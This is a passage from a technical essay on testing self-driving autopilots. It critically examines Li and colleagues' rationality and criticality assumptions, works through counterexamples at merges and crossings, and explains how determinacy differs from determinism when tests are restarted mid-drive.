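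The earlier papers use stricter conditions. For a merge, the 2024 paper adds the arriving vehicle's own stopping distance, *B*(*vl*), so that this vehicle has room to brake after the ego vehicle joins the road ahead of it. For a crossing, the ego vehicle must leave a critical zone of length *cd* before the arriving vehicle enters the zone, so the ego vehicle must travel *x*ₑ + *cd* instead of *x*ₑ. The table applies these conditions to the example, assuming that the arriving vehicle also brakes at 4 m/s² and that the crossing is 24 m long, as in the 2024 experiments.

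| Condition | Least *x*ₐ | Least *x*_f |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict at a single point (2025) | 39.4 m | 13.1 m |
| Merge, with room for the arriving vehicle to stop (2024) | 67.5 m | 13.1 m |
| Crossing with a 24 m zone (2024) | 68.8 m | 25.1 m |

In the crossing, *x*ₑ and *x*ₐ are distances to the entrance of the zone, and *x*_f is measured from its exit.

The difference also affects which autopilots the theorem about whole journeys covers. Its proof uses Bozga and Sifakis's clearance condition, which includes the arriving vehicle's stopping distance for crossings as well as merges. An autopilot that goes first when the arriving vehicle is 45 m away satisfies the 2025 condition but not this one, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

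At traffic lights, arriving vehicles have to wait at red, so *x*ₐ is replaced by time limits. The ego vehicle must enter the intersection before yellow turns to red, and leave it before the lights on the other road turn green. In the 2024 experiments, yellow lasted 3 seconds, and then all the lights were red for 2 seconds. The car in the example would take 2.6 seconds to enter a 24 m intersection and 4.6 seconds to leave it, so it could cross if the light changed to yellow at the start of the test.

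### A corner or a curve?

On a chart with *x*ₐ and *x*_f as its axes, the two conditions for going first define a rectangular region with its corner at (*x̂*ₐ, *x̂*_f). Li and colleagues stated in 2025 that a safe progress policy is possible only inside this region. The example is enough to test this claim, though the calculation does not come from their papers.

Suppose the arriving vehicle is 50 m away and the front vehicle is only 7 m beyond the conflict point. This case is outside the region, because *x̂*_f is 13.1 m. If the ego vehicle accelerated at 2 m/s², it would hit the front vehicle. But it has more time than it needs, so it can accelerate more gently. At 0.6 m/s², it reaches the conflict point at √(25 + 24) = 7 m/s, after (7 − 5)/0.6, or about 3.3 seconds. The arriving vehicle takes the same time to cover its 50 m, so the first condition is just met. From 7 m/s, the ego vehicle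 can stop in 49/8, or about 6.1 m, which is less than the 7 m available. By the formulas' own standard, it can therefore safely go first. Accelerating at 0.65 m/s² would leave a small margin on both distances, since it requires only 49.4 m and 6.4 m.

Each rate of acceleration has its own pair of limits.

| Acceleration | Speed at the conflict point | Least *x*ₐ | Least *x*_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s | 60.0 m | 3.1 m |
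| 0.6 m/s² | 7.0 m/s | 50.0 m | 6.1 m |
| 1.2 m/s² | 8.5 m/s | 44.3 m | 9.1 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 39.4 m | 13.1 m |

Together, these points lie on a curve. Under constant acceleration, the average speed is halfway between the initial and final speeds, and the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop within *x*_f is √(2*b* · *x*_f). The arriving vehicle must therefore be at least

*x*ₐ = 2 · *x*ₑ · *vl* / (*v*ₑ + √(2*b* · *x*_f))

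away. In the example, this holds for values of *x*_f between 3.1 m and 13.1 m.

The ego vehicle can do better still by accelerating hard and then braking before it reaches the conflict point. With the front vehicle 7 m beyond that point, constant acceleration requires the arriving vehicle to be at least 48.1 m away. If the ego vehicle instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for 15.9 m and then brakes at 4 m/s² for the remaining 4.1 m, 40.4 m is enough. No way of driving can reduce the required distance below *x̂*ₐ, because full acceleration all the way gets the ego vehicle to the conflict point soonest. The limit on *x*_f, unlike the limit on *x*ₐ, therefore depends on how the vehicle drives.

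The corner is exact only if the autopilot has a single way of going first. This is true of the lane change in the 2024 paper, because the ego vehicle keeps a constant speed. For merging and crossing, the paper's limits rest on stated assumptions, including that the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can until it has crossed, and that the arriving vehicle drives as fast as the speed limit and the space ahead allow. The paper notes that where these assumptions don't hold, there may be safe ways to go first even below *x̂*ₐ or *x̂*_f. It describes the region of safe progress as a union of rectangles, whose edge can be stepped or curved. The 2025 statement leaves out this qualification.

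If an autopilot tried to go first with the arriving vehicle at 50 m and the front vehicle at 7 m, and crashed, it would still be at fault, because it could have stopped and waited. The curve matters more for choosing tests. Compared with the corner, the case with distances of 50 m and 7 m gives the ego vehicle more time but less room to stop, so passing either test doesn't imply passing the other. Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments varied both distances from 0 to 320 m, first in 40 m steps, then more finely wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going first. A search like this can follow a curved boundary, which a single test at the corner would miss.

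## What is a rational autopilot, and what may a tester infer from one?

Finding the hardest version of a traffic conflict saves work only if an autopilot that passes it would also pass the easier versions. Graham's schedules show that this isn't guaranteed, because a system can do worse when its task becomes easier. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it never does worse on an easier task. They took the term from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who used it to answer a different question.

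### Newell's principle

Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, wanted to predict what an intelligent agent will do without knowing how it works inside. An observer needs to know only the agent's goals, the actions open to it, and what it knows about its surroundings. Newell's principle of rationality is that an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. People reason like this every day. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to turn up.

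Li and colleagues quote a slightly different version, in which a system that wants to reach a goal, and knows that some act will achieve it, does that act. They cite Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) and Verschure and Althaus's *A real-world rational agent* (2003) for it. Verschure and Althaus took the sentence from a 1990 work by Newell.

Changing "selects" to "does" alters the principle's meaning, because in 1981 Newell used "select" to mean putting an action on a list of candidates. If braking and accelerating would both prevent a crash, both go on the list, and the principle does not determine which one the agent performs. Newell also pointed out that the principle contains no notion of a best action. Li and colleagues interpreted the principle more strongly, taking it to mean in 2024 that a system works in the best possible way, and in 2025 that an autopilot always chooses the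 most appropriate of the possible control policies.

The principle is also hard to test because it depends on what the agent knows. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle predicts its behaviour. If an autopilot crosses safely ahead of a car 42 m away but crashes when the car is 55 m away, an observer could still call it rational in Newell's sense by concluding that it did not know which manoeuvre was safe in the second case. A tester therefore needs a different rule, one that such a crash would contradict.

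### From what is possible to what the autopilot does

In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues turn the principle into a rule about the distances of the arriving and front vehicles. If safe progress is possible for one pair of distances, it is also possible for any pair in which both distances are at least as large. This rule concerns only what the vehicle could do, so it would hold even for a car whose software always crashed.

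The 2025 rule concerns what the autopilot actually does. If a rational autopilot passes a test with distances *x*ₐ and *x*_f, Li and colleagues infer that it will also pass with any larger distances. This is the rule that lets testers run fewer tests, and it does not follow from the 2024 rule.

To state the 2025 rule for test cases in general, they define a criticality order. Let Safe(*t*) be the set of control policies that are safe in test case *t*. Then *t*′ is less critical than *t* if

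Safe(*t*) ⊆ Safe(*t*′),

which means that every policy that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. The order compares only cases with the same road layout and the same starting state of the ego vehicle.

Li and colleagues describe the number of safe policies as falling when a case becomes more critical, but this is not enough to infer that a car that passes a harder case will pass an easier one. The easier case could have many more safe policies and still make the policy that was safe in the harder case dangerous. Some testers instead rank starting positions by the density of traffic, by the shortest time to collision that could arise, or by the share of possible outcomes that are safe. These rankings put any two cases in order, but they have the same weakness, because a car that passed the case ranked harder could fail the one ranked easier by driving in exactly the same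 way. Density has a further problem, because crowded traffic often moves slowly and may be less dangerous.

With the order defined by inclusion, the inference has four steps:

1. The autopilot passes the hard case *t* by following some policy *p*, so *p* is in Safe(*t*).
2. The case *t*′ is less critical, so *p* is also in Safe(*t*′).
3. If the autopilot followed *p* in *t*′, it would therefore pass.
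4. The autopilot passes *t*′.

The first three steps are valid for any autopilot, but the fourth needs an assumption. In *t*′, the other vehicles are in different places, the sensors deliver different data, and the autopilot may follow a different policy.

The earlier example shows how this can go wrong. The ego vehicle is 20 m from the conflict point, drives at 5 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The arriving vehicle drives at 15 m/s. Suppose the arriving vehicle starts 42 m away and the front vehicle stands 14 m beyond the conflict point. The autopilot accelerates fully and reaches the conflict point in 2.6 seconds, before the arriving vehicle, which needs 2.8 seconds. If the arriving vehicle starts 55 m away instead, it needs 3.67 seconds, and full acceleration would get the ego vehicle across with a second to spare. But an autopilot designed for comfort might use the extra time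 to accelerate at only 0.2 m/s². It would then take 3.72 seconds and crash, although it had more safe options than before.

### A strong and a weak reading

Rationality can have a strong or a weak sense here, and the method needs only the weak one. In the strong sense, a rational autopilot follows a safe policy whenever one exists. It would therefore pass every fair test, because a fair test is one that the vehicle can pass. Assuming strong rationality means assuming that the system is correct, which leaves nothing to test, and a single failure in a fair test would refute the assumption. Newell's principle amounts to roughly the same assumption for an agent that wants to avoid collisions and knows the outcome of everything it could do.

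The weak reading allows an autopilot to fail. It requires only that success carries over to less critical cases. If *A*(*t*) is the policy that the autopilot follows in case *t*, the requirement is:

if Safe(*t*) ⊆ Safe(*t*′) and *A*(*t*) is in Safe(*t*), then *A*(*t*′) is in Safe(*t*′).

An autopilot that is rational in the strong sense is also rational in the weak sense. If it passes *t*, then *t* has at least one safe policy, so *t*′ has one too, and the autopilot will follow one. The converse is false. An autopilot that crashed in every test would satisfy the weak requirement, because that requirement applies only when the autopilot passes a test.

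A less extreme example is a car that ignores the arriving vehicle and always drives the same way from a given start. Its policy is the same in *t* and *t*′, so if it is safe in the harder case, it must be safe in the easier one. A hard test would quickly show how badly this car drives, so weak rationality is no sign of good driving. The method needs it only to make the results of a few tests informative about others.

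The assumption also doesn't follow from the larger number of safe options. The comfortable autopilot had every option that had worked at 42 m, and some more, but it chose badly. Graham's scheduler likewise could have left its fourth processor idle but didn't. A tester can't derive the assumption from the physics of the vehicles, because it is about how a system chooses.

### Is a more distant vehicle always an easier case?

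To use the order, a tester must know which of two cases is less critical. Nobody can list all the safe policies for each case, so Li and colleagues compare the other vehicles' movements. In the 2025 paper, they state that one case is less critical than another if, at every moment, its arriving vehicle is at least as far from the conflict point and no faster, and its front vehicle is at least as far beyond that point and no slower. They claim that any policy that is safe in the more critical case is then also safe in the less critical one.

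This rule can fail when the arriving vehicle is slower, as in the earlier example of an ego vehicle that planned to pass just behind it. It can also fail when only the arriving vehicle's distance changes. The following counterexample does not come from Li and colleagues' papers.

Suppose the careless car covers its 20 m at a steady 5 m/s, reaching the conflict point after 4 seconds. If the arriving vehicle starts 15 m away at 15 m/s, it passes the conflict point after 1 second, and the careless car crosses 3 seconds later. If the arriving vehicle starts 60 m away at the same speed, both cars reach the point after 4 seconds and collide. The distance rule classes the 60 m case as easier, which contradicts the definition of the order, because a policy that is safe in the 15 m case crashes in the 60 m case.

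For these two cases, the true order is the reverse. The ego vehicle needs at least 2.6 seconds to reach the conflict point from its starting position, even at full acceleration. An arriving vehicle that passes after 1 second will be gone by then, so the ego vehicle can't hit it. If the front vehicle is in the same place, everything that is safe at 60 m is therefore also safe at 15 m.

For any fixed policy, the dangerous starting distances of the arriving vehicle form a band. The condition for two cars to be in the critical zone together, derived earlier for the merge, gives its limits. With a zone of 5 m on either side of the conflict point, the careless car can collide if

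|4 − *x*ₐ/15| ≤ 5/5 + 5/15,

which means for *x*ₐ between 40 m and 80 m. It crosses behind an arriving vehicle that starts nearer than that, and ahead of one that starts further away. As a tester moves the arriving vehicle back from the conflict point, the same driving goes from safe to dangerous and back to safe.

The careless car therefore passes some tests in which the arriving vehicle is very close, and a tester learns as little from these as from the irrelevant tests in which the vehicle is far away.

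### Repairing the order

The distance rule becomes valid if the order includes only policies that stop before the conflict point or cross ahead of the arriving vehicle.

- If the ego vehicle stops before the conflict point and stays there, it doesn't matter when the arriving vehicle comes.
- If it crosses ahead in the harder case, it also does so in the easier one, because an arriving vehicle that is at least as far away at every moment can't get there sooner. The front vehicle also leaves at least as much room at every moment. After a merge, the arriving vehicle is behind the ego vehicle, and since it is no faster and no closer than in the harder case, it has at least as much room to brake.

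These are the cautious and progress policies that Li and colleagues use to derive their conditions. The repair therefore changes little in the calculations, but it changes what a tester may conclude from a passed test. If the ego vehicle passed by crossing behind the arriving vehicle, that does not imply it would pass when the arriving vehicle is farther away. To distinguish this case, an oracle should record which vehicle crossed first as well as whether there was a collision.

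One complication is that a cautious car eventually leaves the yield sign. If it stops, lets the arriving vehicle pass and then sets off, it has crossed behind that vehicle. The tester can handle this by ending the first test when the car has stopped. Setting off is then a new test case, in which the arriving vehicle is the next one on the main road, or one that might be just out of sight.

Another solution would be to compare driving rules instead of fixed movements. "Wait until the other car has passed, then go" is safe whether the other car starts at 15 m or at 60 m, although the ego vehicle sets off at different times. Li and colleagues' order can't express this, because it compares sequences of positions and speeds, and the rule produces a different sequence in each case.

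### A pass by waiting

Even with the repaired order, testers have to distinguish two ways of passing. Suppose an autopilot waits when the arriving vehicle starts 15 m away, but when that vehicle starts 38 m away, the autopilot accelerates fully and reaches the conflict point about a tenth of a second too late. Waiting would have been safe in both cases. The autopilot has passed the harder case and failed the easier one, which violates the weak requirement.

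Li and colleagues do not count this crash as irrational. They call it a transition failure, a misjudgement near the point where the autopilot switches from waiting to going. They reserve the term "irrational" for failures in cases less critical than one the autopilot has already passed, and in the chart they use to explain this, those cases lie in the region where safe progress is possible. The rule that fits their classification is therefore narrower than the weak requirement:

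if *t*′ is less critical than *t*, and the autopilot passes *t* by going first, it also passes *t*′ by going first.

Under this rule, an autopilot that successfully goes first with distances of 42 m and 14 m will also do so with 55 m and 14 m, or with 42 m and 30 m. If it waits or crashes at 55 m and 14 m, it can't successfully go first at 42 m and 14 m. It might wait safely or crash there, and a tester can find out which only by running that test.

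A pass by waiting supports much weaker conclusions. If an autopilot waits for a vehicle 30 m away, rationality does not imply that it will also wait for one 20 m away. An autopilot that waited at 30 m and crashed at 20 m would not break the rule, because it never went first successfully. The tester has to make a separate assumption or test the more dangerous cases as well.

None of these inferences requires exact values for *x̂*ₐ and *x̂*_f, the limits for going first, which testers can often only estimate. Li and colleagues suggest trying distances around the estimates and drawing conclusions from the tests that the autopilot passes. An error in the estimates then affects which distances the tester tries, but not whether a conclusion is valid.

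### Cases that no order can rank

Two cases cannot always be ranked by how critical they are, because sometimes neither case's set of safe policies contains the other's. The table gives four cases for the ego vehicle in the example, which brakes at 4 m/s², and shows the steady acceleration at which it could go first. These figures use the same formulas as before and, again, are not from Li and colleagues' papers.

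| Arriving vehicle | Front vehicle | Steady acceleration that works |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 1.12 to 2.00 m/s² |
| 55 m | 8 m | 0.25 to 0.97 m/s² |
| 55 m | 20 m | 0.25 to 2.00 m/s² |
| 45 m | 8 m | none |

With distances of 45 m and 20 m, the ego vehicle has little time but plenty of room to stop, so it has to accelerate briskly. With 55 m and 8 m, it has more time but must arrive slowly enough to stop within 8 m. Each case needs its own test because no steady acceleration is right for both. An autopilot that always accelerated hard would pass the first test but hit the front vehicle in the second, while one that always accelerated gently would fail the first and pass the second.

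A pass in either test counts for the case with 55 m and 20 m, because that case is less critical than both. A single harder test, at 45 m and 8 m, is more critical than both, but it cannot replace them for an autopilot that always keeps its acceleration steady. To go first in that test, the vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s² up to 8 m/s and then hold that speed. It reaches the conflict point after 2.8 seconds, ahead of the arriving vehicle, which needs 3 seconds, and it can still stop within 8 m. No steady acceleration achieves this, so an autopilot that always keeps its acceleration steady should wait, and the tester would learn nothing about the other two cases. For such an autopilot, the tester needs a set of hard cases such that every other case in which the autopilot could go first is less critical than at least one of them.

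The definition compares only cases with the same start, so it does not order cases with different starting speeds. A slower start can be easier in one respect and harder in another. If the ego vehicle started at 3 m/s instead of 5 m/s, it would need less room to stop, so the front vehicle could be 11.1 m beyond the conflict point instead of 13.1 m. But it would also take longer to get there, so the arriving vehicle would have to be 48.3 m away instead of 39.4 m. A pass at one speed is therefore not evidence about another without further assumptions about how the vehicle accelerates and brakes. Rationality also does not let a tester infer anything about intersections from merges.

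If two cases have exactly the same safe policies, each is at least as easy as the other, so a rational autopilot that successfully goes first in one must also do so in the other. Rotating the whole scene on the map creates such a pair, because distances and speeds stay the same. In the 2024 experiments, however, some autopilots passed a test in one orientation and failed it in another.

Adding a vehicle that should not matter has a similar effect. Li and colleagues placed LMDrive, the autopilot built around a large language model, at the entrance to a merge, with an arriving vehicle 35 m from the merge point. LMDrive merged ahead of that vehicle. They then added a second arriving vehicle at 45 m, behind the first. Any maneuver that puts the ego vehicle ahead of the first vehicle also puts it ahead of the second, so the added vehicle did not rule out any way of merging first. But LMDrive waited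 until both vehicles had passed.

### When caution is irrational

LMDrive did nothing dangerous by waiting, but it broke the rationality rule. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues distinguish two ways an autopilot can break this rule in an easier case. It can cause an accident or violate a traffic rule, or it can wait although it was able to go first in a harder case. In 2025, they called the second irrational overcaution. For example, an autopilot is overcautious if it goes first when the arriving vehicle is 42 m away but waits when the vehicle is 55 m away.

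Whether such waiting is irrational depends on the autopilot's goals. If its only goal were to avoid collisions, Newell's principle would permit either waiting or going. But an autopilot also has to get its passengers to their destination. Newell added a second principle for agents with several goals: if some actions achieve two goals together, the agent selects from those. Going first at 55 m avoids a collision and makes progress, while waiting only avoids a collision.

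Suppose an overcautious autopilot sometimes waits unnecessarily but never crashes in a case less critical than one in which it has successfully gone first. If it goes first safely in a hard case, a tester can still infer that it will be safe in easier ones, but not that it will go first in them. Under nominal conditions, the drivers behind keep enough distance to stop, so an unnecessary wait causes only delay, which can mean a queue at a busy side road.

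An autopilot can also be too cautious without being irrational. Li and colleagues mention one that always yields at an empty intersection, which may pass safety tests while frustrating its users and holding up traffic. If it never goes first, it has no success for the rule to extend to other cases, so it can't break the rule. Testers would need a separate check on progress to detect this excessive caution.

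Unpredictable waiting can also hide a danger. The 2024 search began with steps of 40 m. If an autopilot waited at both 40 m and 80 m, the results would show no switch between them and so no reason to test the distances in between. A search of this kind would then miss a crash at 50 m if the autopilot tried to go first there.

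## What does determinacy add, and how does it differ from determinism?

Rationality lets a tester count one passed test for many arrangements of the other vehicles, but only if the ego vehicle starts at the same distance and speed in each. Determinacy extends the result to some other starting distances and speeds. The ego vehicle goes through many combinations of distance and speed on its way to the conflict point. If the autopilot is determinate, the pass also counts for tests that start from any of those combinations.

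### Repeating a test and restarting it

A deterministic autopilot makes the car move in exactly the same way whenever a tester repeats the same test.

Determinacy concerns what happens when the tester starts a new test from the middle of an old one. Suppose a car begins to brake at 30 m/s and later passes a lamp post at 27.5 m/s. The tester starts a second test with the car at the lamp post, moving at 27.5 m/s, and the other vehicles where they were at that moment. If the autopilot is determinate, the car behaves as it did after that point in the first test.

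An autopilot can be deterministic without being determinate. For example, an autopilot that always waits half a second after a test starts before it brakes is deterministic, because it does the same in every repetition. But if a test starts with the car at the lamp post, the car drives on for half a second without braking, whereas in the first test it was already braking when it got there.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose an autopilot always brakes below 10 m/s and always accelerates above it, each at a constant rate, but chooses between the two at random at exactly 10 m/s. In a merge that starts at 10 m/s, the car sometimes waits and sometimes goes first, so the autopilot is not deterministic. But if the tester restarts it at 9 m/s, it keeps braking, and at 11 m/s it keeps accelerating. Only a restart from the first state, which just repeats the test, can turn out differently.

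Under the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues, a determinate autopilot may choose between several ways of driving, as long as it continues consistently with the one it has chosen. Determinism, in their terms, excludes any choice, as in classical physics.

### Building a drive one step at a time

In the notation used earlier, the autopilot responds to the test case (*q*₀, *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ) with the control policy *q*₀, …, *q*ₙ. Restarting after *i* steps means running the test case (*qᵢ*, *sᵢ*, …, *s*ₙ). The autopilot is determinate if its response to this test case is *qᵢ*, …, *q*ₙ for every *i*.

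One way to guarantee this is to calculate every new state from the current one with a fixed function *π*:

*π*(*q*, *s*) = *q*′.

From *q*₀ and *s*₀ the function gives *q*₁, from *q*₁ and *s*₁ it gives *q*₂, and so on. It has no other inputs, so how the car reached *qᵢ* doesn't matter. A restart from *qᵢ* produces the same next state as before, and therefore the same state after that.

Let *pol*(*q*, *S*) be the sequence of states that the car goes through from *q* while its surroundings go through the sequence *S*. If *S* consists of a first part *S*₁ and a second part *S*₂, and *q*\* is the state that the car reaches at the end of *S*₁, then

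*pol*(*q*, *S*₁*S*₂) = *pol*(*q*, *S*₁) *pol*(*q*\*, *S*₂).

This is the composition property. Driving the whole way gives the same states as driving the first part, stopping the test, and starting a new one from the state the car had reached. The equation is exact if *pol*(*q*, *S*₁) leaves out *q*\*, the first state of the second part. The definitions in the 2025 paper list this state twice, but nothing else depends on the repetition.

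The converse also holds for a deterministic autopilot that can't foresee the traffic. If the autopilot is determinate from every start, the tester can define *π*(*q*, *s*) as the state it reaches one step after a fresh start from *q*. Any longer drive through *q* must continue as the fresh start does, so the same *π* describes the whole drive. For such an autopilot, determinacy therefore means that *q* and *s* contain everything that influences what the car does next.

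### Braking with and without a delay

Stopping in front of a fixed obstacle is the simplest manoeuvre on which to check the property. Let *VB*(*v*, *x*) be the speed left after braking over a distance *x* from speed *v*. Determinacy requires that

*VB*(*v*, *x* + *δ*) = *VB*(*VB*(*v*, *x*), *δ*).

The left side is the speed after one uninterrupted stretch of braking. The right side is the speed when the tester interrupts the braking after distance *x*, starts again from the speed the car has reached, and lets it brake for a further distance *δ*.

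Braking at a constant rate *b* meets this condition. The speed is *VB*(*v*, *x*) = √(*v*² − 2*bx*), so every metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, and it doesn't matter where the tester divides the distance. Braking at 5 m/s², a car stops from 30 m/s in 900/10 = 90 m. After 14.4 m it has slowed to 27.5 m/s and has 75.6 m to go. A car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s also needs 27.5²/10 ≈ 75.6 m to stop.

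The braking rate does not have to be constant, as long as it depends only on the speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s stops in 95.8 m if it brakes at 4 m/s² above 20 m/s and at 6 m/s² below 20 m/s. It covers 18.0 m while slowing to 27.5 m/s, and a car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s stops in the remaining 77.9 m, allowing for rounding.

If the car that brakes at 5 m/s² also has the half-second delay at each fresh start, it needs 105 m to stop from 30 m/s, with 15 m covered before it brakes and 90 m while braking. It just passes a test with a wall exactly 105 m ahead. During that test, it is travelling at 27.5 m/s when the wall is 75.6 m away. If the tester restarts it from there, it covers 13.75 m before it brakes and needs 89.4 m in all to stop, so it hits the wall at 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h.

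Every repetition of either test gives the same result, so nothing about this autopilot is random, but it doesn't satisfy the braking condition. Over the 13.75 m after the lamp post, the car in the original run slows from 27.5 to 24.9 m/s, while the restarted car is still travelling at 27.5 m/s.

Because of the delay, an autopilot like this has no single stopping distance *B*(*v*) for each speed, so the rule that selects fair tests by comparing *B*(*v*) with the distance available can fail. A tester who measured *B*(27.5) from fresh starts would get 89.4 m and reject a test with only 75.6 m as impossible for this car, although the car had just stopped safely from that position.

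A restart can differ from the original run and still be safe. Suppose an autopilot brakes at 6 m/s² for the first three seconds and at 4 m/s² after that. It stops from 30 m/s in 81 m, with 69.0 m still to travel when it has slowed to 27.5 m/s. If it restarts at that speed, it brakes hard for another three seconds and needs only 66.8 m. The autopilot is not determinate, but passing the original test still implies passing the restarted one. For stopping, the tester only needs to know that a restart never takes more distance than the rest of the original stop.

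Random choices need similar care. If an autopilot picks either 4 or 5 m/s² at the start of each test and keeps to it, each braking rate satisfies the condition by itself. But a car that stopped within 90 m at 5 m/s² might pick 4 m/s² after a restart at 27.5 m/s. It would then need 94.5 m to stop but have only 75.6 m left. The tester can rely on the inference only if the autopilot makes the same choice again, or if every choice it could make is safe.

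### Going first leaves no safe side

For a car that is going first, a restart can go wrong in two ways. If it accelerates less than before, the arriving vehicle may get to the conflict point first. If it accelerates more, it may be too fast to stop behind the front vehicle. For the speed *VA*, which takes the distance before the speed, the condition is

*VA*(*x* + *δ*, *v*) = *VA*(*δ*, *VA*(*x*, *v*)).

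If this holds for all distances, the restarted car has the same speed as before at every point on the road, so it takes the same time. It then again meets both limits for going first.

If the ego vehicle accelerates only after a half-second delay, restarting it partway can make it arrive too late. Suppose it starts 20 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s, holds that speed for half a second, then accelerates at 2 m/s². It reaches the conflict point after 2.87 seconds, just ahead of an arriving vehicle that starts 43.5 m away and takes 2.9 seconds at 15 m/s. Halfway there, the ego vehicle is moving at 7.4 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 17.9 m away. If the test restarts from this moment, the delay repeats, so the ego vehicle takes 1.27 seconds to cover its last 10 m, while the arriving vehicle needs only 1.19.

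Another autopilot might accelerate at 3 m/s² for the first second of a test and at 1 m/s² from then on. From the same start, it reaches the conflict point at 9.5 m/s and, braking at 4 m/s², can stop within 11.4 m, short of a front vehicle standing 12 m beyond the conflict point. One second into this run, the car is doing 8 m/s and has 13.5 m to go. If the tester restarts it there, it accelerates at 3 m/s² for another second, reaches the conflict point at 11.4 m/s, and needs 16.1 m to stop, so it hits the front vehicle.

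### What the tester's description leaves out

In all these examples, the autopilot's behaviour depends on something other than position and speed, either the time since the test started or the choice it made at the start. *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) distinguishes a system's internal state from its output, which is all an outsider can observe. Two internal states can have the same output, so what looks to the outsider like one situation can continue in two different ways.

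The faulty lamp described earlier had this problem. After two presses it was off, as it had been at the start, but in its hidden third state. Two more presses gave "on" and "on". If a tester had instead returned the lamp to its starting state, which looks the same, two presses would have given "on" and "off".

How much a description has to include depends on the system. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the example of two planets, modelled as ideal points with mass. Anyone who knows their positions and velocities at one moment can infer every later state, without knowing how the planets got there. A description of a car may also have to include its history, because its software may store information about past events. The paper argues that determinism is a property of the chosen model as well as of the system itself, which is also true of determinacy.

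Under Li and colleagues' definition, a vehicle's state can include any relevant attribute as well as position and speed. But in their tests of end-to-end autopilots, they describe each vehicle's starting state only by a distance and a speed, which leaves out at least three things that can affect what the car does next.

Current acceleration is the easiest to see. In the formulas Li and colleagues published for Apollo in 2024, deceleration starts at zero and rises by up to 4 m/s² every second, so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach the maximum of 6 m/s². A car in the middle of a hard stop may already be braking at 6 m/s², while a car that starts a test at the same speed has to build up to that rate. Li and colleagues found that a restart needed extra room in three of the four modular autopilots, and attributed this to braking rates that depend on the time since braking began as well as on speed.

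They had already removed the randomness from these autopilots by fixing the random seed for Carla's autopilot and the aggression setting for LGSVL's, switching off Apollo's multithreading, and making Autoware run its modules in strict order. This made the results reproducible, although Autoware then showed only one of its possible behaviours. It did not make braking determinate in Apollo, Autoware or Carla, because a fixed seed does not stop the braking rate from starting again from zero.

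Filters, which smooth out noisy measurements, are another kind of memory. Suppose an autopilot estimates the arriving vehicle's speed by starting from zero and moving a fifth of the way to the latest measurement each cycle. If the vehicle is doing 15 m/s, the estimate is 3 m/s after one cycle and 13.4 m/s after ten. In the original run, the autopilot calculates that a vehicle 45 m away will arrive in a little over 3 seconds, and waits. One cycle after a restart, the estimate is 3 m/s again, so the autopilot calculates 15 seconds and may pull out.

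The controller may also have modes. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) describes a controller that moves the car between fixed speed levels. It goes up a level when there is room to accelerate to the next level and then stop, and down a level when the free distance shrinks to the braking distance. A car at a speed between two levels could be on its way up or down. If the vehicle ahead is moving, the tester may not be able to tell which from the distance to it, and would also have to know the controller's mode.

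Bozga and Sifakis avoid such memory in their 2022 speed policy, which calculates the new speed in each cycle from the current speed and the free space ahead.

### Can a fuller description restore determinacy?

For Apollo's braking formula, adding the car's deceleration to the tester's state is enough to determine the rest of a stop. At the end of a stop, the deceleration falls by 2 m/s² every second. From a deceleration of *a*, this takes *a*/2 seconds and reduces the speed by *a*²/4. The car must therefore start easing off the brakes when its speed drops to *a*²/4, which is 9 m/s at full braking. Until then, it increases its deceleration or holds it at the maximum. Li and colleagues do not state this rule, but it follows from Apollo's limits and gives the same 50 m for a stop from 20 m/s as their calculation. Because the rule uses only the current speed and deceleration, a car restarted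 from a state that includes both, with its brakes already on, will finish the stop as before.

This requires more tests. On the grid used earlier, the worst cases for a merge had 20 million starting positions. If the tester also has to vary the ego vehicle's acceleration from −6 to 2 m/s² in steps of 1 m/s², the number of cases rises ninefold to 180 million. Varying a filter's estimate of the arriving vehicle's speed as well, with 20 possible values, raises it to 3.6 billion. That is almost half of the 8 billion cases the tester started with before fixing the other cars' speeds.

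A tester can at least read Apollo's limits from its formulas. A neural network may carry many numbers from one cycle to the next without anyone knowing which matter. If it carried 100 numbers, each with only two possible values, it would have about 10³⁰ internal states.

In principle, a tester could define the state to include everything that has happened since the start of the test. Every deterministic autopilot would then be determinate, but the tester would gain nothing, because restarting the car from the lamp post would mean giving it the memory of the whole drive up to that point, and the second test would repeat the end of the first.

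Each variable added to the state also reduces the range of cases that one test covers. If the state needs only position and speed, passing a test that starts at 30 m/s covers any car that is 75.6 m from the wall at 27.5 m/s. If the state includes deceleration, the test covers only those cars that are already braking equally hard. A car that is cruising at 27.5 m/s when the wall comes into view needs a separate test, and is in greater danger because it has not started braking.

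### Which tests a pass covers

Determinacy extends a pass to the remainder of the same drive, because Li and colleagues define a successful scenario as one in which every state has the required properties and the last state is one of the desired final states. If this is true of the whole sequence, it is also true of any part that runs to the end. Rules about the sequence as a whole can be an exception. For example, a car has to stop at a stop sign before it enters the junction. If a test starts after the car has moved off, it doesn't include the stop, so the oracle might fail the car.

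A pass covers only the states the car actually went through. In the delayed merge, the ego vehicle was 10 m from the conflict point at 7.4 m/s when the arriving vehicle was 17.9 m away. Determinacy lets the tester count this state as passed, but not one in which the ego vehicle is doing 6 m/s at the same point or the arriving vehicle is 15 m away. The car has only one speed at each metre of a 20 m drive, so the drive covers about 20 of the 20 million starting positions on the grid.

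The other vehicles also have to continue as they did the first time. This is easy to arrange if they follow a script. But in the simulations where the arriving vehicle has its own autopilot, a restart can wipe that autopilot's memory too. If the outcome then changes, the arriving vehicle may be the cause rather than the one under test.

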